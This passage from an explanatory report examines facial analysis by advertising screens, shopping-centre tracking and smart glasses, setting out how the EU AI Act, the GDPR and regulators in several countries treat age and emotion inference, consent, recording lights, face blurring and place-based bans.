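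Network Rail denied analysing passengers' emotions. According to The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*, a spokesperson confirmed that the system had sent images to Amazon to record passengers' gender and age range, but said that this part of the programme had ended. The reports of emotion detection and Network Rail's denial could both be partly true, because Amazon's Rekognition can return an emotion label that the customer ignores. The Independent's *AI cameras used to detect train passengers’ emotions without them knowing* reported that passengers had not known about the analysis. Big Brother Watch lodged a complaint.

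Processing the pictures locally would have kept them from Amazon, but it would not have changed the purpose of the analysis. Accepting a camera that looks for people on the tracks does not mean accepting one that measures how satisfied passengers look.

### Billboards, tobacconists and shopping centres

The Toronto screens had been in place for about three years before a Reddit post drew attention to them in November 2025, according to The Peak. The operator told Berkovich and other journalists that it used the technology only to measure audiences. But The Peak reported that the screens chose adverts by the age and gender of passers-by. The difference matters for the argument about harm because a screen that only measures audiences does not treat anyone differently on the spot. Canada's privacy commissioner does not appear to have published any findings yet.

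IAB Canada's *OPC Takes Aim at Biometrics*, an advertising association's guide, explains that networks may use age and gender estimates to plan their schedules or to trigger a different advert when the audience is probably adult. Both uses are normal in the industry.

The Czech tobacconist chain Traficon began testing such a system in March 2026. Its cameras alert staff when a minor seems to be in the shop, and its screens then stop showing adverts for tobacco and alcohol. The screens can also advertise jewellery to women, motorbikes to men and Lego to children. A company spokesman said the system was for protecting minors, not for marketing. But Trojánek (2026) points out in *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá* that Traficon's marketing director spoke of wanting to understand how adverts affect customers' behaviour.

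Trojánek, who writes for a Czech digital-rights group, accepts the company's statement that it stores no personal data and has no record of earlier visits, but objects that the system mainly benefits advertisers. Hiding tobacco adverts from teenagers is a benefit, although a shop could do this without a camera by not showing those adverts at all. Showing motorbike adverts to men doesn't protect teenagers, so it needs a separate justification even if it uses the same estimate.

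The Westfield shopping centres go further, without using facial recognition. Spider's Web's *Akceptuję kamery w sklepach. Ale to już przegięcie* (2026) reports that the owner is extending software from the French company Digeiz across its European centres and will start testing it in two American centres in the first half of 2027. The group runs 65 centres, which receive more than 900 million visits a year.

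Digeiz's software links pictures of the same person from different cameras, partly by the colours and shapes of their clothes. It can reconstruct a visitor's route through the building and also estimates age and sex. The owner learns which groups visit which shops, how long they stay and where else they go on the same visit. According to the Warsaw centre's privacy notice, dated March 2024, the system keeps the extracted data for up to 24 hours and managers receive only anonymous totals. Visitors cannot object to the processing, according to the notice, partly because it would be difficult to set up a way to do so.

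Westfield's chief executive says the technology helped raise the average rent increase in new leases from about 10% to 14%. For a shop that used to pay €100,000 a year, that is an extra €4,000 a year. Rents rise for many reasons, so the cameras may not explain the whole difference, but the owner evidently considers the totals valuable. Visitors supply the data and get nothing obvious in return. The Spider's Web article acknowledges why a landlord would want the technology and notes that online shops have analysed their visitors for years, but adds that visitors to a website can at least partly limit the tracking.

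### What the EU AI Act regulates

The EU's AI Act applies to some inferences about people even if the operator never identifies them. Its definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require unique identification, so measurements that software takes from a face to estimate age can qualify. The measurements must still be personal data. If an operator could show that its momentary images were not personal data, neither these parts of the AI Act nor the GDPR would apply.

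Two definitions matter for the shop's screen. An emotion recognition system is one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. A biometric categorisation system assigns people to categories based on such data, unless this is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A screen that estimates age and sex performs biometric categorisation. It is unlikely to qualify for the exception, because it can show adverts without estimating either.

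Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't protect shop customers, because they are not at work. But it does protect staff, so a screen that estimated a shop assistant's mood would probably break the law even if the shop had bought it to watch customers. A university would face the same problem if a snack machine like those at Waterloo guessed students' moods as well as their ages.

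The Act also bans biometric categorisation of individuals to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. A shop screen that guessed passers-by's politics would be banned even if its guesses were poor. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorisation in law enforcement. The dataset exception allows developers to label test pictures by race when they check a system for bias.

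The 2026 amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened a related permission. According to the recitals, developers and users of systems outside the high-risk class may also process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. The bias must be likely to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. A shop that wanted to guess its visitors' ethnicity to correct a slightly low head count would struggle to meet that test.

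**High-risk uses.** Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is always high-risk. Categorisation is high-risk if it infers a sensitive attribute, such as health or ethnic origin. Age and sex are not among these attributes, according to *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which the Commission issued in May. The draft's examples of systems that are not high-risk include one that personalises adverts by gender and a vending machine that checks whether a customer is old enough to buy tobacco.

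The draft gives the unreliability of emotion labels as one reason for being strict, in terms close to those of the psychologists who reviewed the evidence. Under the draft, a call centre that infers callers' emotions for statistics is using emotion recognition whether or not it means to identify them. So is a concert organiser who scans the crowd to find where the mood is turning aggressive, because the software has to assess individuals first. But a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile is only observing an expression. A shop could therefore count smiles in front of an advert, but if it reported them as satisfied customers, it would have a high-risk system.

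Developers and users of these systems have more time to meet the high-risk duties, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the new date for this group of systems as 2 December 2027.

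**The duty to inform.** Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation professionally has had to inform the people exposed to it. This is the rule that matters most to the shop, and the amendments did not postpone it. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) confirms that the rule covers sorting by age or gender, even when the system is not high-risk. The operator must inform everyone, including children, by the time the system first analyses them. For example, if cameras sort visitors to an exhibition room into age groups, the Commission suggests a visible notice at each entrance.

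A screen on a pavement has no entrance where a notice could warn people before the camera detects them. If the camera detects faces at five metres and a passer-by can read the notice only from two, she walks three metres before she learns of the analysis. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, that takes about two seconds, and software that takes seven readings a second will have analysed her about 15 times. To warn her in time, the shop would have to put up larger signs further away or shorten the camera's range.

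The AI Act does not require the notice to give the purpose of the analysis, although data protection law may. The duty is therefore the same for a system that counts people by age and one that offers young people a discount. According to the guidelines, a notice does not make an otherwise unlawful system lawful. Police and other authorities may use such systems without telling people where the law permits this for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards.

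For different versions of the shop's screen, the position in December 2026 is as follows. The entries on smiles and clothes rely on the Commission's draft:

| What the screen does | Status under the AI Act | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Counts faces | Neither definition applies | No duty to inform under the AI Act |
| Estimates age and sex | Biometric categorisation, not high-risk | Duty to inform since August 2026 |
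| Counts smiles as smiles | Not emotion recognition | No duties for emotion recognition |
| Reports smiles as satisfaction | High-risk emotion recognition | Duty to inform now; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Infers a health condition | High-risk biometric categorisation | Duty to inform now; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Infers politics or sexual orientation | Banned | Unlawful since February 2025 |
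| Infers the mood of shop staff | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Unlawful since February 2025 |
| Sorts people by their clothes | Not biometric categorisation | No duty to inform under the AI Act |

Westfield's system combines the last kind of sorting with estimates of age and sex. The draft guidelines treat clothes and accessories as non-biometric, and one of their examples is police following a suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline. The routes Digeiz's software reconstructs may therefore fall outside these rules, although they reveal much more about a visit than an age label does. If the software estimates age and sex from faces, bodies or the way people walk, the centres must tell visitors about those estimates.

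National market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules. Fines for breaking the duty to inform can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty does not apply to personal, non-professional use. A shop must tell passers-by that its screen estimates their age, but the AI Act does not require this of a man whose glasses estimate ages for his own amusement. If he regularly earned money from it, he would count as a professional user.

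## Consent from people in front of the camera

Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear act, so passers-by who are told that a screen estimates their age and just keep walking have not consented. Consent must also be informed, so people must know beforehand who wants their data and why. It must be specific to a purpose, and free, meaning that they can refuse without being worse off. They must be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it.

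The table applies these conditions to four people:

| Person | Informed? | Specific? | Free? | Able to withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone owner who sets up face unlock | Yes, if the set-up screen is clear | Yes, for unlocking | Yes, since a passcode also works | Yes, by deleting the faceprint |
| Shopper who passes a screen with a sign | Only if she reads the sign in time | Only if it gives the purpose | Only if there is another way past | Too late for the frames already analysed |
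| Employee whose work laptop checks attention | Yes, if the employer explains it | Only if the employer sticks to the purpose | Doubtful | Only if withdrawing costs him nothing |
| Stranger who meets someone wearing camera glasses | Usually not | No | No | No |

The phone owner's consent can meet every condition, but device owners often agree to more than they realise. *Smart glasses* (2026), a compendium published by the French authority CNIL, compares the approaches of the G7 countries' data protection authorities as of June 2026. It questions the quality of consent that a company bundles with its general terms or makes a condition of using the device. It also mentions a California class action alleging that Meta failed to disclose that contractors would review videos from its glasses. If the allegation is true, even the wearers had not given informed consent. Consent to a selfie age check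 is also weaker than consent to face unlock, since a user who refuses the check may lose access to the service.

The shopper could clearly signal consent by scanning a code on the screen. Security Management's *Toestemming vereist voor filmen uit billboard* mentions an app or a QR code as ways to obtain consent for cameras in billboards. However, a scan doesn't identify which face belongs to the person who agreed. If three people are in view and one has scanned the code, the screen will analyse all three unless it waits for the other two to leave. Withdrawing consent is even harder, because the screen can leave a shopper out next time only by recognising her, which would require a faceprint.

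An employee depends on the employer for his wages, so his agreement may not be free even if he fully understands the software. The Berlin Group, an international working group of privacy regulators, recommends that wearing smart glasses at work be voluntary and that employees who decline not suffer for it. If the software inferred the employee's emotions, the AI Act's ban would apply even if he had agreed.

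Getting consent from strangers is hard simply because there are so many of them. If a wearer passes 300 people during an hour's walk through a city and needs 20 seconds to explain the glasses to each, the explanations would take 100 minutes. The G7 compendium accepts that getting consent from people in the background of a recording can be practically impossible.

### Who is responsible for the glasses

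European data protection law may not apply to the wearer, who is usually a private individual. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October as preliminary guidance, applies the GDPR's household exemption to these devices. The regulation does not cover wearers who use the glasses for a purely personal or household activity, such as translating a conversation in a private setting. The board reads this exemption narrowly. Wearers become responsible as controllers, the GDPR's term for those who decide why and how to process personal data, if they post a video on a public social media account or use the glasses for professional or political purposes. Even an exempt wearer may break other laws, including criminal law.

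The EDPB has left it unclear whether the exemption covers a common case, in which a wearer photographs a stranger on a train and sends the picture to one friend. The example in its statement covers a wearer who shares a photo or video only with a relative or friend, and does not specify who is in it. The press release refers instead to photos and videos "of family members or friends", which does not include strangers.

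Hamburg's data protection authority, which published a study of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in September, would probably not exempt that picture. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026), the authority compares a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers to someone wearing a body camera. It also considers the exemption lost whenever the wearer lets Meta train AI on the recordings, because the data then serves Meta's purposes as well as the wearer's. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises the result as a general bar on recording anyone outside the wearer's close family and friends.

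The household exemption does not cover companies. The board considers the maker of the glasses, or the provider of a linked app, to be a controller if it determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of the processing. The board gives the example of a company whose AI answers a wearer's question by analysing a camera image that shows other people. That company must meet its own duties and should not rely on the wearer to inform bystanders.

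Makers of smart glasses have a duty to warn bystanders, and wearers who fall outside the exemption have a duty of transparency too. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, is therefore only partly right to summarise the board's position as a duty on makers, not wearers. The board also asks all wearers to respect other people's privacy, which it says includes telling them about the glasses.

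Local processing makes it less clear whether the maker is responsible under the GDPR. If the glasses estimate a stranger's age and send nothing to the maker, the maker can argue that only the wearer decides when to use the feature and keeps the result. But the maker chose what the software infers and built it into the product. If regulators accepted the maker's argument and the wearer was exempt, the stranger could hold nobody responsible under the GDPR. Friends who appear in a phone's photo album are in a similar position under Illinois law.

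The board's chair, Anu Talus, says the warnings could include bright lights, sounds, smartphone notifications and distinctive designs. She wants them to be "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date", including in public spaces.

### What people want

The French authority, CNIL, surveyed 2,128 people online about smart glasses between 22 and 29 January 2026, as a sample of the French population over 18. CNIL reported in June, in a notice also titled *Smart glasses*, that 67% thought the glasses posed a risk to people's privacy. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. Respondents expressed distrust, unease, worry and annoyance. They were particularly concerned about consent and the right to control one's image, misuse such as deepfakes, and what happens to the data.

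People can think a product poses a risk without refusing to be recorded by it. German figures come closer to measuring refusal. The industry association Bitkom's guide, *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), cites a representative survey of people aged 16 and over, in which 76% did not want other people to record them with smart glasses and 82% thought clearly visible marking of recordings was important. Yet 43% had used such glasses or would like to. If all three figures cover the same respondents, at least 19% were open to using the glasses but did not want to be recorded by them.

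These answers concern recording. Bitkom's guide stresses that a camera can process an image for a moment without storing it, as a local face classifier does. The published figures don't show whether people who object to a stranger filming them would mind more or less if the glasses only estimated their age and deleted the frame.

### Whether anyone notices the light

Most camera glasses use a small light to show bystanders that the camera is on. The Hamburg investigators found that the light on Ray-Ban Meta glasses was essentially invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. It worked only for people who stood close to the wearer and looked straight at the frame.

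The light also signals some uses better than others:

| Use | First-generation glasses | Second-generation glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a video | Alternates between dim and bright | Alternates between off and bright |
| Asking Meta's AI about the surroundings | Glows dimly | Stays off |

A bystander who has learned to look for the light would therefore get no warning when someone wearing the newer model asked the AI to describe her. Wearers can also hide the light. The glasses are meant to block the camera when the light is covered, but the investigators found stickers and paints that the glasses did not detect. The glasses also checked for a covered light only at the start of a video, so a wearer could cover it a moment later and keep filming.

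User studies raise similar doubts. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey, describes a two-week diary study in which 15 wearers reported that glare, distance and crowds could make the light hard to notice, and that people who didn't know the glasses might not understand it. *VueBuds* (2026), a paper on earbuds with cameras, cites earlier research in which bystanders did not realise that a tap on the glasses had started a recording unless they also heard a spoken cue.

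Neither the diary study nor the Hamburg test measured what share of passers-by notice the light. The diary study relied on what wearers thought other people could see, and Hamburg tested only the hardware. According to the G7 compendium, several authorities have complained about the lack of comprehensive field tests. Such a test would be simple. A manufacturer could have people wear the glasses in a street and a café, then ask those nearby what they had seen.

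A physical shutter might work better than a recording light. According to *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), participants in an earlier study strongly preferred shutters to lights because they could see that the lens was covered. A recording light may not indicate face analysis that saves no pictures, but a closed shutter stops it. However, a shutter can't reassure people who haven't realised the glasses have a camera, and an open shutter doesn't show what the software is doing.

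### Legitimate interest and notices

The GDPR lets a controller process personal data without consent if it has another legal basis, such as legitimate interest. *Smart glasses*, guidance from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), lists both consent and legitimate interest as possible bases for using the glasses. To rely on legitimate interest, the controller must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

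Hamburg's authority concluded that this balance would favour the bystander in most everyday situations, because the glasses can record more covertly than a raised phone. Wearers can improve their position by wearing a visible sign or announcing that they are recording. This gives bystanders a chance to object or turn away, but the legal basis is still legitimate interest, not consent.

Regulators disagree about how far notice can replace consent for advertising screens. The Dutch authority, the AP, told the advertising industry that companies almost always need consent to film recognisable passers-by from billboards, Security Management reports. It made an exception for cameras that count people and register only their outlines. In Japan, a company could rely on a sufficiently specific notice instead. According to the Japanese authority's position in the G7 compendium, a company whose screen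 captures an identifiable face and chooses adverts by age or gender must specify that purpose clearly, publish it or notify people, and keep to it, even if the company deletes the image immediately.

### Banning the glasses from certain places

A ban by place removes the need for each bystander to notice the glasses and object. The Express Tribune's *Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026), a Reuters survey of restrictions, covers most of the cases below. The Express Tribune's *Britain bans smart glasses from parliament* (2026) adds the British parliament:

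| Place | Restriction | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York state courts | Visitors must hand over glasses that can record | In force since 20 July |
| Schools in Oslo | Ban on smart glasses | Introduced in August |
| Courts in England and Wales | Ban on Meta's smart glasses | In force |
| UK parliamentary estate | Ban on wearable cameras, including badges and some earbuds | Starts on 7 December |
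| Norwegian parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres | Temporary ban on AI glasses | Government plans to propose it |
| Australian government workplaces | Possible ban on camera glasses | Under consideration |

Norway's plan also covers schools, healthcare facilities and fitness centres (McNeal, 2026, *The first national ban on smart glasses could happen soon*). The government wants time to decide which devices need permanent rules.

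Such bans are easiest to enforce where staff already check people at the door. A New York court can take the glasses for safekeeping, but nobody inspects visitors to a Norwegian beach, and the glasses look like ordinary sunglasses. The British parliament's ban doesn't cover phones and current smartwatches. That difference is defensible because people usually have to hold up a phone to film with it. A ban by place also doesn't protect people a wearer passes on the street outside.

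Some campaigners want to stop the sale of the glasses instead. In August the German organisation HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers (*Big Brother is watching*, 2026). According to Notebookcheck, German law prohibits marketing a device that looks like an everyday object and is intended to film or listen to people unnoticed, with penalties of up to two years in prison. The dispute may depend largely on whether the recording light makes filming noticeable enough, so Hamburg's tests carry some weight. Bitkom prefers education and better product design to a ban.

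Dutch consumer and digital-rights groups asked a court in late November to halt sales of AI camera glasses. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) had already advised consumers not to buy the glasses after studying six models on sale in the Netherlands. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) reports that the AP had earlier said violating bystanders' privacy with them is "almost always" prohibited. The AP can't impose a general ban on its own. The British government said in November that it was considering limits on where people may use the glasses and who may buy them.

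Soares reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a coordinated EU position, citing face recognition and gaps in the protection of bystanders. The European Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, agreed that safeguards are needed but expressed confidence in the existing rules.

### Warnings on a bystander's phone

Smart glasses communicate with the wearer's phone over Bluetooth. An app on another phone can listen for signals that identify the manufacturer and warn its user that camera glasses may be nearby. The Berlin Group suggested in 2015 that very small devices could broadcast their own signal for this purpose.

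A Bluetooth signal, unlike a light, can pass through a crowd or a thin wall, but the app's warning is vague. Unless the glasses also broadcast what the camera is doing, the app can't detect whether they are recording, analysing faces or playing music. It may not show which of 20 people in a café is wearing them, and it may react to another product from the same manufacturer. It also protects only people who have a suitable phone and have heard of the app. Even if the warning were perfect, its user could only leave or ask the wearer to stop.

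### Blurring faces automatically

Software can also hide bystanders without waiting for them to object. Google announced in November 2026 that its new glasses are designed to redact bystanders' faces before its Gemini AI model processes an image for the wearer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, notes that this is only the intended design and recommends testing it. Google also keeps these images out of AI training and ad targeting. The announcement describes redaction for questions to Gemini, not for photos and videos saved to the gallery.

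The glasses have to detect a face before they can blur it, so Google's privacy feature relies on the same kind of software as a screen that measures its audience. It processes every bystander's face, although only to hide it. A low detection threshold makes sense here, as it does in a newsroom's blurring tool.

Blurring faces is harder in video, because one clear frame can be enough to recognise a person. If a detector misses a face in 1% of frames, a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second will contain three unblurred pictures of it on average. Tracking the face between frames can fill such gaps. Tests of detectors on darker-skinned people suggest that some groups' faces may be missed more often than others'. Blurring a face also doesn't hide a name badge, a voice or distinctive clothing, which the Hamburg authority says can make a bystander identifiable.

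Another design lets bystanders choose whether their faces are blurred. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* describes a prototype, BystandARIA, in which a bystander carries a light that flashes a coded signal to turn the blurring on or off. In controlled tests, the software detected 85% of the signals and took 50 milliseconds per frame, enough for 20 frames a second. Lighting, distance and movement affected the results. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of tensions between wearers and bystanders, considers such systems impractical because people would have to carry a special device in case they met someone wearing camera glasses.

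Blurring everyone by default avoids that burden and reduces the harm of recording people without their consent, but they still haven't consented. *Mind the Gap* points out that bystanders also can't see that the blurring is happening. A woman facing the glasses therefore has no more reason to trust them, even if the software works perfectly.

Google's terms of use also require wearers to agree not to record people without permission, and Google may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms. Google Play, its app store, bans apps that use the glasses' camera to identify faces in real time. The app-store ban restricts what the glasses can do, but the promise not to record people depends on the wearer, and the European board says companies should not rely on wearers to meet the companies' own duties.

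### Does going out in public imply acceptance?

Defenders of public filming often argue that people who walk down a street accept being seen, and that a camera captures only what others there can see. In Ireland, people who discover videos of themselves online, including pranks filmed with smart glasses, can often do little about it legally, according to the broadcaster RTÉ.

The argument that people consent to face analysis by going out in public is weak. Someone who accepts being seen has not agreed to an age estimate, a recording or publication, which are separate purposes. People can't realistically refuse to go out, and they can't withdraw from a video they don't know exists. In France, CNIL says Article 9 of the Civil Code guarantees a right to privacy in all places, public and private. Recording someone's image in a private place without consent can bring a year in prison and a €45,000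 fine.

The argument is stronger against requiring consent for every picture, which would make it nearly impossible to photograph a festival or film a police officer hitting somebody. But those uses are justified by their value to the photographer or the public, and that justification doesn't extend to estimating the age of everyone on the pavement. Japanese courts have similarly considered a camera's purpose. According to the G7 compendium, they tend to dismiss complaints about fixed cameras that weren't installed to follow a particular person, but glasses combined with face recognition and location data could track someone as she moves around, which could lead to a different result.

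### What blind users gain

The glasses can help blind people by reading out menus, identifying objects or assisting with navigation, without occupying the hand that holds a cane. Meta has donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland, according to PPC Land. A complete ban would take these benefits from blind users to prevent misuse by other people. The British parliament allows exceptions on medical or disability grounds, according to The News International's *Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses face ban across UK Parliament estate* (2026).

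Hamburg's authority also considers that a visually impaired wearer's interest in finding their way and taking part in social life may outweigh a bystander's, depending on the case. One of its reasons is that a cane, guide dog or armband often makes such wearers recognisable. This is less convincing than the appeal to need, because bystanders can tell from a white cane that someone can't see well, but not that their glasses contain a camera.

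How much privacy bystanders have to give up depends on the task. Reading a menu requires no faces, so Google's redaction would not affect it. Telling a blind woman whether the person opposite is smiling requires seeing that person's face but not identifying them, so redaction would remove something useful to her. Telling her which friend has come in requires recognition. She can ask her friends for permission before storing their faceprints, and they can later ask her to delete them. But the glasses would still have to compute a faceprint for each stranger who came into view.
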